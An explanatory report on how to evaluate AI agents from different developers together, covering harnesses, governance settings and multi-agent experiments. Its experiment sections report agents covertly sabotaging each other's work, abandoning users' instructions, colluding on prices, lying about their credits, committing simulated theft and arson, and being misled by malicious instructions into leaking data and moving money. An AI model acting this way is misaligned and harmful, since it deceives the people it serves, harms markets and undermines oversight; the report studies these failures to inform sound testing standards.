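# Evaluating AI agents from different developers together: what a shared standard would need to cover

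## What is being tested, and who is involved

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task over many steps. The model plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, receives the result and continues from there. Companies already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some have begun to let them negotiate purchases. As suppliers and customers do the same, agents from different companies interact. A *joint evaluation* is a test that places agents from several developers in the same environment. Tests of each agent alone can miss failures that arise only when agents interact. Anyone drafting rules for joint evaluations first needs to know exactly what goes into the test and who supplies each part.

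### Models, harnesses and agents

The *model* is the trained network that turns text or images into output. On its own it cannot place an order or delete a file. The *harness* is the software that lets it do so. It passes the model's output to tools, feeds the results back, keeps memory and runs the loop until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses "harness" more narrowly for the software that runs the loop, and "scaffold" for what adds tools, memory and access to services. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues for a single word because the software keeps reassembling the scaffold while the agent runs, so the two parts do not stay distinct. The single word is more practical for testing, since an evaluator has to record both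 parts anyway.

An *agent* is a model together with its harness, instructions, tools and permissions. A company could use the same model to buy servers and to sell them. The buying agent would be told to pay as little as possible and have access to the purchasing budget, while the selling agent would be told to protect the margin and have access to the stock list. Permissions matter as much as instructions. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety, points out that a model without write access cannot cause the same file-based failures as a model that can edit the files.

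The harness alone can also make a measurable difference. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct rules under five harnesses. The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly with a harness that included a reviewer, but 82.1% with one in which it could reach the policy only by searching for it. This took it from the most compliant of the four models to the least. A bank that tested the first agent and deployed the second would have nearly three times the errors it expected. Another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, showed no significant difference between harnesses, but an evaluator cannot know in advance which models the harness will affect.

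### Populations, compositions and runs

A *population* is a set of agents that can affect one another, whether by exchanging messages or by other means, such as editing the same file or responding to each other's prices. Its *composition* is the number of agents of each kind and their roles. One buyer facing three sellers that all use the same model is a different composition from one buyer facing three sellers that each use a different model.

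In Project Vend, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop, and the composition of agents changed while the business stayed the same. The original shopkeeper agent, Claudius, lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs moved to newer models and updated the instructions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also added an "AI CEO" agent above Claudius to define business goals and approve strategies. The shop became profitable, but the models, the instructions and the surrounding software all changed in the same phase, so the result does not show what the AI CEO contributed. A joint evaluation meant to measure the effect of a composition has to hold the other elements fixed.

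A *run* is one complete execution of a test scenario with one composition. Model outputs vary, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently, and evaluators need many runs to estimate how often a failure occurs. Within a population, they may distinguish the *focal agents*, whose behaviour they are assessing, from the *background agents*, which the focal agents have to interact with. A background agent may be a *reference agent*, a fixed, documented agent that stands in for another so that results remain comparable across tests.

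### Who can see and change what

A joint evaluation involves four parties. The *developer* trains the model or builds the agent under test. Different companies may do these two jobs, and Reid and colleagues describe a growing trade in ready-made agents from specialist suppliers. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work and sets its task. The *platform operator* runs the marketplace, code repository or other service where agents meet. The *evaluator* runs the test and reports the result. One organisation may hold several roles, as Anthropic did in Project Vend. The table shows the usual division of roles when a company sends an agent to buy servers in an online marketplace.

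| Party | Can normally see | Can normally change | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the buyer's model | The model's internals and training; requests to the model, if it hosts the model and its terms allow access | The model and its built-in safeguards | The suppliers' agents; most of what happens in the marketplace |
| Deployer (the buyer) | Its own agent's instructions, permissions and logs; the messages its agent exchanges | Instructions, tools, spending limits, choice of agent | The internals of a rented model; the suppliers' instructions and logs |
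| Platform operator (the marketplace) | Offers, messages and transactions that pass through it | Entry conditions, message formats, rate limits, suspensions | The agents' instructions and internal records, unless its terms require disclosure |
| Evaluator | Everything that happens inside its own test environment | The scenario, the composition and the number of runs | Whatever the other parties do not hand over |

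If a supplier runs its agent on its own computers and connects it over a network, the evaluator can record what the agent does but cannot tell from that record alone which model was running. One way to address this is *attestation*, which is signed evidence, usually from hardware, that a particular program or model ran.

### One purchase in three settings

How much any of these parties can do depends on the rules that bind the agents' owners. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Their example for one setting, the purchase of server hardware, can illustrate all three.

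Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an employee tells an assistant agent that the team needs servers, and the assistant passes the request to a purchasing agent, which prepares an order for a human supplier. The company can read both agents' logs, change their permissions and stop them, but failures still occur. In a travel-booking example from Reid and colleagues, an assistant forwards a request in free text and leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. In the server example, the missing item might be the delivery site. The company can fix this without anyone else's consent by introducing a form with required fields, so that the second agent stops and asks when a field is empty.

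Agents under singular governance can come from different developers. The assistant may use one company's model and the purchasing agent another's. Where an outside vendor runs the model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the organisation as jointly deploying one agent. The three settings therefore differ in who sets the rules for a population, and a company may need to test several developers' agents together even if they all stay within its own systems.

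Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents under an agreed set of rules. The company now sends its purchasing agent into an online marketplace, where suppliers' agents negotiate on price, quantity and delivery. In Reid and colleagues' example, the buyer authorises spending of up to $20,000. Partway through the negotiation, which takes several days, the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the beginning, and it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer cannot simply cancel, because the supplier may already have allocated stock, so its practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have made its own agent check again before committing, but only the shared framework can provide a cooling-off period that binds both sides.

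This case is slightly ahead of current practice. Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues regard having agents on both sides as a near-term extension of a working system.

In *open environments*, no one governs the whole system. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, the purchasing agent searches the public internet and may have no information about who owns the seller's agent, or even whether the seller is an agent. It picks up a product-comparison tool from a public directory. If that tool skews the comparison or copies the data that passes through it, no review board can remove it and the buyer has nowhere to appeal. For such settings, Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as untrusted and either keeping the agent's powers narrow or relying on standards that participants adopt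 voluntarily.

Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation moves from one setting to another through its own deployment decisions, but their warning about human counterparties complicates this. If a supplier replaces its sales clerk with an agent without telling the buyer, the buyer's system is no longer under singular governance, even though the buyer changed nothing. A test plan that assumes a human counterparty can therefore go out of date without the deployer knowing.

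### The joint evaluation gap

Suppose the buyer wants to know, before the negotiation starts, how its agent will behave with the suppliers' agents. The buyer cannot inspect those agents' design, configuration or running state, or copy them into its own test environment. Each supplier has the same problem with the buyer's agent. Reid and colleagues call this the *joint evaluation gap*, meaning that no single participant can evaluate the whole system the agents form. The gap exists because some behaviour appears only when the agents interact, and organisational boundaries hide the parts needed to reproduce the interaction.

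A partial workaround is for the buyer to test against stand-ins, which are agents it considers plausible, including copies of its own. Reid and colleagues accept this as a fallback but rate it below a joint test, because the result depends on the buyer's assumptions about how other organisations build their agents. These assumptions can be badly wrong even when the buyer guesses the right model. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of harness safety, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time under the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% under Nanobot. A buyer that rented the supplier's model and ran it in a different harness could misjudge the attack success rate of the supplier's agent by a factor of four.

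The better remedy is a shared test environment where all participants enter their agents and can see the results. A supplier does not necessarily have to reveal its instructions or its lowest acceptable price, since its agent only has to take part. But if suppliers keep this information private, participants may see that a negotiation failed without being able to tell why.

The kind of gap also differs between the settings. Under singular governance, the organisation can assemble its own agents for a test, and the remaining difficulties are cost and realism. In open environments, no one can require an unknown counterparty to take part, and the number of possible counterparties is unlimited, so deployers have to test against simulated adversaries. A standard for joint evaluation could have the most immediate effect under federated governance, because a marketplace or a group of trading partners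 can make participation in the test a condition of entry.

### Standards and benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring method that lets evaluators compare systems. A *standard* is an agreed set of definitions, procedures, reporting requirements and conformity rules. The conformity rules determine when someone may claim to have met the standard. Reid and colleagues use the word similarly, for external frameworks against which assessors check a system's conformance, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A standard may require a particular benchmark, but the benchmark alone does not specify how an evaluator must run it or what a developer may claim based on the score.

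The harness can affect results even when only one model is tested. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports two scores for the same model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations. Both scores are correct, but a reader who saw either without knowing the harness could easily draw the wrong conclusion. ARC Prize names the harness for each score, and a standard would make that disclosure compulsory.

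There are many benchmarks for agent safety but little agreement on method. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 of them in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found inconsistent threat models and incompatible metrics. They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10, providing no evidence that the rankings agreed. Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover three categories of risk, and a model may resist one kind of attack but fail at another. Still, a developer free to choose its benchmark could present the same model as relatively safe or relatively unsafe. Li and colleagues propose minimum reporting standards for future benchmarks, which would be one part of a full standard.

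For the server purchase, a benchmark might consist of fifty simulated negotiations and a score for how often the buyer's agent exceeds its spending limit. A standard would have to define what counts as exceeding the limit when the limit changes during the negotiation. It would also specify how many suppliers' agents take part, which developers they come from, and how many runs the evaluator completes. Finally, it would specify which harness versions and permissions the report lists, and what result the agent needs for the marketplace to admit it.

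## Why separate tests do not show how agents behave together

The operator of the server marketplace would not learn how agents behave towards one another by asking each company to test its own agent separately and admitting every agent that passes. An agent's behaviour depends on what it meets, including other agents' offers, edits and replies, because the model chooses each step in response to the instructions, tool results and messages it has received. Since a test shows behaviour only under the conditions it contains, a test without the other agents cannot show how an agent responds to them.

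Agents that pass tests alone may also do well together, but their separate results give the operator little reason to expect it. The more an agent's behaviour changes with its partner, the weaker that reason is.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, measured such changes with small text mazes. Two agents each received a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden, and they had to agree on every move. Most of the 32 models could solve at least part of a maze alone, but virtually all of them did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Results also depended on which agent spoke first. On a scale where 1 means the pair reached the goal, OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. In a sample conversation that o3 opened, it fixed a coordinate system and asked for the missing cells. When o3 spoke second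 in another sample, it partly copied its partner's looser style and no longer tried to map the whole maze.

A developer could test its agent against a script that sends offers and replies, but a fixed script sends the same messages whatever the agent does. When two agents interact, each responds to the history of messages and actions so far, and its response becomes part of the history that the other responds to. The history they produce in deployment therefore depends on both agents, and a developer that has only one of them cannot work out what that history will be.

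The rules of the interaction also shape these histories. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) list several: who can address whom, what each agent can see, whether the agents act in turn, and what they remember. They recommend varying these conditions deliberately, because seeing a group fail does not show why it failed.

### A book about flies for $23.7 million

The problem can arise without language models. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the cause by tracking the prices from day to day, and explained it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) gives the publication date of Eisen's account as 22 April.

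Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price for the book to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.268, so each cycle raised both prices by about 27%, and they doubled roughly every three days. Early on, Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57. Applying both factors eight more times gives a price within $100 of the $23,698,655.93 peak, which the book reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

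Each rule made some commercial sense. profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that the other seller did not own the book, relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer, and would then have bought profnath's copy to fill the order. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and the other seller's gives $127.06, and neither price moves again. Testing profnath's rule against a copy of itself would have been misleading, because the two copies would have kept undercutting each other and the price would have slowly fallen.

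A careful reviewer could have noticed from either rule alone that it had no upper limit, which is a good reason to keep separate tests. Anyone who knew both rules could also have predicted the spiral by multiplying two numbers. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that no one can deduce from its single components. The prices were not emergent in this strict sense, but joint tests are still justified because no one had both rules and examined them together. Companies that cannot see into each other's agents are usually in the same position. Language-model agents are a harder case, because not even the developer has a single number that describes how its agent responds to a rival.

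### Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which agents that seem unproblematic alone interfere with each other. In one, three agents running the same model were each told to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at the start, and each instruction would have been harmless by itself. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

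With every model, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other's work, sometimes covertly. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting out the others or never settled. The runs counted as truces include some with Mythos models in which one agent had already won by force before it reversed course. They also include several Mythos 5 episodes in which the agents held a performance contest between the three languages and the losers gave up their users' instructions. An evaluator who recorded only the final state would miss both the use of force and the abandoned instructions.

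Agents can also fail together even when their instructions do not conflict. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. An agent alone on the system might well have got its jobs through this way and passed a test. Anthropic gives figures for only this run, so they do not show how often a queue would collapse.

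The pricing experiment placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices. All had the same wholesale cost, and each was to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When it removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion, but the evidence for the first is stronger because the agents stated their agreement. Competition can also lead identical sellers to charge the same price, so matched prices indicate collusion only if they are above the competitive level, and Anthropic gives no markup figure. If Anthropic is right about both outcomes, a marketplace cannot prevent collusion just by banning private messages.

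The clearest comparison between separate and joint performance comes from a test in which agents had to pool facts. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these favoured the better one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority of the votes. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models succeeded between 17% and 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected if each group had tossed a coin. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups failed because of how they discussed the facts, not because the agents couldn't weigh the evidence.

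Separate tests can also miss useful or dangerous abilities. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266, using 27 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). Agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but Anthropic had confined them to the core of each project, and within those areas both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so independent searches would not have shown everything the group could find.

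All the agents in these experiments were Claude models, and in the conflict over the server software, all three agents in an episode ran the same model. The experiments therefore show failures of interaction, but not between agents from different developers. A mixed group might reach a truce less easily because its members are worse at anticipating each other. It might also be less likely to flood a queue because its members do not all choose the same tactic. Only experiments that mix developers can show which effect is larger.

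### Why similar agents can fail at once

Agents with the same model, harness and context tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a software project at once, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name. The duplicate names did no harm, but this tendency becomes dangerous when the choice concerns a shared resource or risk.

A little arithmetic shows why separate failure rates do not reveal this. Suppose two agents each fail at a task with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ. The probability that both fail is

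p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two agents each fail 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time when their failures are independent, 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% of the time when they are fully correlated. The expected number of failures is the same in all three cases. A deployer with a hundred fully correlated agents would see no failures 90% of the time and a hundred simultaneous failures the other 10%. Developers could estimate the correlation without running their agents together, but they would have to give the agents the same tasks and share the result for each task, not just the overall score.

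Using models from different developers may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to test questions and found substantial agreement even when both models were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated link between them. Errors were more correlated between models that shared characteristics and between more accurate models, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

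A group of models can be less accurate than its best member. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that gpt-4.1 and Claude models also share confident errors, but the evidence is thin. It rests on 46 questions, and one of the comparisons had only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant.

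Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option can attract unrelated models. To allow for that, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) pairs repeated answers from two models and divides the number of pairs in which both gave the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one was wrong. It compares the result with a baseline that reflects the two models' error rates and how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. Agreement above the baseline suggests a link between the two models. The raw figure still matters to anyone who depends on several agents, since a shared error does the same damage whatever caused it. All of these studies used test questions, so actions in a shared environment may not be correlated to the same degree.

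Whether agents coordinate also depends on how they differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Two agents instructed to maximise long-term profit ended up charging 22% above the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. But when the two agents ran models of different sizes, it stayed at 21%, with the smaller model following the larger one's prices. These agents all came from one model family, so the experiment does not show how agents from different developers would behave, but it suggests that they could still push prices up together if they had the same instructions and data.

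Mixed groups also have more misunderstandings. Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models, some of which came from the same developer. Even copies can lack a common convention, though. In one typical misunderstanding between two copies of grok-3, one agent gave a position as row and column, and the other read it as column and row. One mixed pair, gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini, did worse than either model did with a copy of itself. A deployer who mixes agents from different developers may therefore get fewer simultaneous failures but more disputes, and has to measure both.

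### Could tests of each agent predict the interaction?

Joint tests are expensive, and the number of possible combinations of agents grows quickly. If evaluators could measure each agent's abilities and tendencies alone and calculate from them how a group would behave, they could skip most joint tests. In the fly book case, two numbers were enough for that calculation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes a similar approach for AI agents.

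The foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, first describes the weaknesses of simulated cooperation problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither defects than if both do. These games are too simple to support conclusions about real deployments, but in more complex scenarios it is hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Results can change with the wording, and models have probably seen the classic games in training. Agents that are bad at pursuing their own goals may look cooperative. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

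It therefore proposes two lines of work. One would establish how a given property affects the outcome of interactions, and the other would measure how far an agent has that property. The candidates fall into five clusters:

- basic motives, such as altruism and patience
- the ability to model itself and others
- communication and commitments
- attitudes to norms
- strategic skill

Most of the foundation's criticisms apply to toy games, and a joint evaluation can use realistic tasks instead. Sensitivity to wording can also distort a test of a single property. The foundation concedes that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. If an agent keeps its promises only to certain partners, an evaluator needs to include those partners in the test to measure its trustworthiness.

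Besides the groups with scattered facts, Anthropic tested single agents that relied on four scripted informants, one of which sometimes lied. The single agents needed to be more suspicious, while the groups needed to give more weight to a lone dissenter. A single "trust" score could not predict both results, because more trust would help the groups and hurt the single agents.

Some evidence supports predicting how agents behave together from their individual properties. Keppo and colleagues used economic theory to predict that differences in patience and in access to data would weaken collusion, and they found this in their experiments. But patience alone did not determine the result. When all the agents were patient, the markup was 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. A prediction would need to account for the composition of the market as well as the properties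 of the agents in it.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a harder case, in which ten copies of one model exchanged information over 20 rounds. Every agent needed facts that others held to complete its tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending a fact, and their instructions told them to maximise the group's revenue. In one variant, software made all the requests, so the result depended on whether the agents shared what they had. In another, software answered all the requests, so the result depended on whether the agents asked for the right facts and submitted their finished tasks.

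The simplest prediction of the group's result is the product of these two component scores. The table gives this product for all eight models, with each score as a percentage of what a simple optimal policy achieved.

| Model | Sharing | Requesting and submitting | Product | Actual group result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.1 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 72.8 | 64.7 |
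| o3-mini | 17.2 | 92.1 | 15.8 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 53.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.6 | 95.3 | 17.7 | 38.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.4 | 25.6 | 22.1 | 30.5 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.1 | 14.4 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

The product of the component scores comes within ten percentage points of the group result for six of the models. It is 21 points too low for GPT-5-mini and 35 points too low for o3-mini. These two models and o3 have almost the same component scores, yet their group results ranged from 17% to 50%. General capability predicted the group results no better, with a correlation of only 0.16. The test was small, with five runs per model and no mixed groups. It also gave the component approach an advantage, because Yadav and colleagues measured the components in groups of ten interacting agents rather than in agents on their own.

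In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different parts of a puzzle and measured how much worse they did than one agent with all of it, using 32 puzzles and 11 models. They then tried to predict this gap from features of the conversations, such as their length and how much each agent disclosed. Their formula accounted for nearly half of the variation on puzzles not used to fit it. When fitted only to pairs of copies of the same model, it accounted for 41% of the variation in mixed pairs, although there were only three mixed pairs and all included gpt-4.1-nano. For a model left out of the fitting, the formula put the results in roughly the right order but got their level wrong, and a marketplace with a pass mark would need the level. Because the features come from conversations between agents, an evaluator would also have to run the agents together before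 making the prediction.

To show that component tests can replace joint tests, researchers would have to measure agents separately and publish predicted failure rates before any joint run. The predictions would have to cover new combinations of agents, including agents from developers whose products were not used to fit the formula, in the harnesses those developers actually use. They would also have to be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as assuming that a new group will fail as often as earlier groups did. Accuracy matters most near the threshold for admission. If the server marketplace accepts overspending in up to 2% of negotiations, predicting a rate of 1% when the true rate is 5% would lead it to admit agents it should reject, even if the predictions rank all the agents correctly. Researchers should also change one property, for example by giving a buying agent a longer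 time horizon, and check that the outcome shifts as predicted, because the property may only be correlated with the real cause.

None of the studies above meets these conditions. The Cooperative AI Foundation sees a role for simulations in checking whether agents interact as expected from their properties, so its approach would need joint runs too. For now, component tests can help an evaluator decide which combinations to try first. If these tests reliably predict one kind of interaction, such as simple purchases at a fixed price, a standard could require only occasional joint tests for that kind and keep full testing for the rest.

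## What experiments with several developers' agents have found

Few experiments have put agents from several developers in one environment. A failure in a mixed group does not show that mixing caused it, since Anthropic's all-Claude groups also sabotaged each other's work and matched prices. To tell whether mixing affected the result, researchers have to give the same task to single-model groups, keep the roles and the harness the same, and repeat both versions often enough to rule out chance. The existing studies vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

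### Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns, which they call worlds, for 15 days with ten agents in each. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every world had the same roles, rules, tools and harness, so the only planned difference was the model behind each agent.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Agents earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant, but they can also ask for credits or steal them. The software also lets them punch each other and set fire to buildings, although theft and violence are crimes under their instructions. They can propose new laws, which pass with 70% of the vote.

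The table shows what share of the agents' actions broke the rules and how many agents survived when all ten ran the same model.

| Model | Survivors in its own world | Violations in its own world | Agents in the mixed world | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 2 | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 3 | 4.2% |
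| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 3 | 0.4% |

The agents in the Grok world fell into cycles of revenge, and all of them died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke hardly any rules but died because they didn't maintain their energy supply. In the mixed world, three agents survived. If each model's agents had done as well there as in their own world, the two Claude agents and three Gemini agents would have survived, for a total of five. A gap of two agents in one run could easily be due to chance.

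Akkil and colleagues write that they ran every configuration "several times" and that the numbers varied but the general outcome of each world stayed the same. Their figures come from one representative run per world. Without the number of runs or the range of results, readers cannot judge how unusual any single event was.

Even for the reported run, the published counts disagree, so differences of a few violations between worlds mean little. Akkil and colleagues count 237 violations in the mixed world, while Emergence AI's own post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives 352 crimes. The paper's breakdown by agent lists 28 acts of arson by an agent called Flora, but its account of Flora's campaign gives a total of 56 buildings.

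The instructions also make violence more likely than it would be in most workplaces. They tell agents that punching or intimidating others raises their "influence", one of the needs they must maintain, and they tell the agent playing the intelligence specialist to take what it can. The rates in the table cannot be assumed to apply to agents that buy servers. Akkil and colleagues also used cheaper models to keep costs down, and the developers' flagship models might behave differently.

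The researchers work for Emergence AI, which builds agents and orchestration systems for businesses, according to Tech Monitor. The company ends its post by calling for formally verified safety architectures, so it has a commercial interest in how customers think about controlling agents. However, Akkil and colleagues have released the prompts, configurations and logs of the reported runs, so outsiders can check their claims.

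### Why a Claude agent turned to theft

Claude agents committed no crimes when they had a world to themselves, but they committed theft and intimidation in a world shared with other developers' agents. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. If so, a developer's own tests could not certify an agent for a mixed market.

The logs support a narrower conclusion, because all three violations came from one Claude agent, Kade, in a single dispute. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Only the two thefts count as crimes under the paper's definition, which covers punches, theft and arson but not threats. The other Claude agent, Lovely, broke no rules.

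The best available comparison is between Kade in the mixed world and the agent with the same role and model in the Claude world. That agent took 1,826 actions without a violation, while Kade took 4,122 actions in total. If mixing had no effect and one episode like Kade's was equally likely to start at any of these 5,948 actions, it would have started in the mixed world 69% of the time, simply because Kade took more actions. The other nine agents in the Claude world also committed no violations, which makes an effect of the surroundings more plausible, but they had different roles and nobody burned down their homes.

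Retaliation also fits the evidence better than learning. If Kade had learned to steal by watching others, it would probably have robbed agents that had done it no harm, yet all three acts were aimed at Flora. The distinction matters for test design because a developer could check for retaliation by putting a scripted arsonist into an all-Claude world, but would need to run agents from different developers together to find out whether they adopt each other's habits.

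Lying followed the opposite pattern. Some agents told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down without help, although the ledger showed that they had credits left. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude world but no deception by the two Claude agents in the mixed world. These counts exaggerate the difference, since the Claude world had five times as many Claude agents and a lie sent to five agents counts as five messages. Still, mixing would seem to make Claude agents worse if an evaluator looked only at crime, but better if the evaluator looked only at confirmed lies.

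### Did mixing restrain the other agents?

Mixing the models seems to have reduced rule-breaking. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed world as in their own, Gemini agents broke them somewhat less often, and GPT-5-mini agents barely changed. If each model's agents had broken rules at the same rate per action as in their own world, the mixed world would have had roughly 380 violations, but Akkil and colleagues counted 237. They think the law-abiding majority may have restrained the Grok agents.

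Another possible explanation is the assignment of roles. Grok ran all ten roles in its own world but only three in the mixed one: the scientist Genome, the capability architect Anvil and the intelligence specialist Blackbox. The violence in the Grok world started between Blackbox, the conflict mediator Anchor and the resource strategist Flora. In the mixed world, Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, so the Grok agents may have been calmer because they no longer had two of the three roles involved.

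Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model, not the role. They cite the risk researcher, which broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions with Claude and 3.6% with Grok. But the Claude figure comes from the mixed world and the Grok figure from the Grok world, so the researcher's neighbours differed as well as its model. Agents with the same model can also vary widely. Among the three Gemini agents in the mixed world, Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, the behaviour analyst Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%. This range of 7.2 percentage points is wider than the drop of about four points in Grok's average.

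The crime rates also depend on timing. The Grok world's rate covers only the few days before all its agents died. In the mixed world, the number of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest could reflect restraint that emerged within the group. But Emergence AI's post reports that the curve flattened when seven of the ten agents died, which suggests a simpler explanation, that fewer agents were left to commit crimes.

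Researchers could make a better comparison by using the released logs to compare Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in the mixed world with the same three agents in the Grok world over the same first days. A new experiment could go further by keeping Grok in these three roles and changing only the models behind the other seven agents. If the three agents then behaved differently over repeated runs, the change in the other seven would be the likely cause.

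Akkil and colleagues describe their observations as illustrations, not causal claims. Their recommendation to test agents in representative mixtures is still reasonable, because a deployer needs to know how a mixture behaves, whatever the reason. But a deployer cannot use their study to predict whether adding another developer's agent will make a population safer or more dangerous.

### The follow-up of September 2026

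Emergence AI released the results of a second experiment, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. The experiment ran eight worlds of ten agents each over 16 days, according to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*. Seven worlds ran one model each (GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Medium 3.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max), and the eighth ran a mix of models. The study had not been peer reviewed when Exame covered it in *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026).

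This time the researchers also staged attacks. In a phishing test, malicious instructions misled a group of ten agents, which leaked information, transferred money, damaged databases and drew in other agents. According to 24tv.ua's *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів*, a Ukrainian summary of a Euronews report, the simulated central bank was burned at the end of the episode. In another scenario, described in Barkley's *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026), agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to remove one of the group. Both cases show how a failure can spread from agent to agent, but not that the spread depends on mixing agents from different developers.

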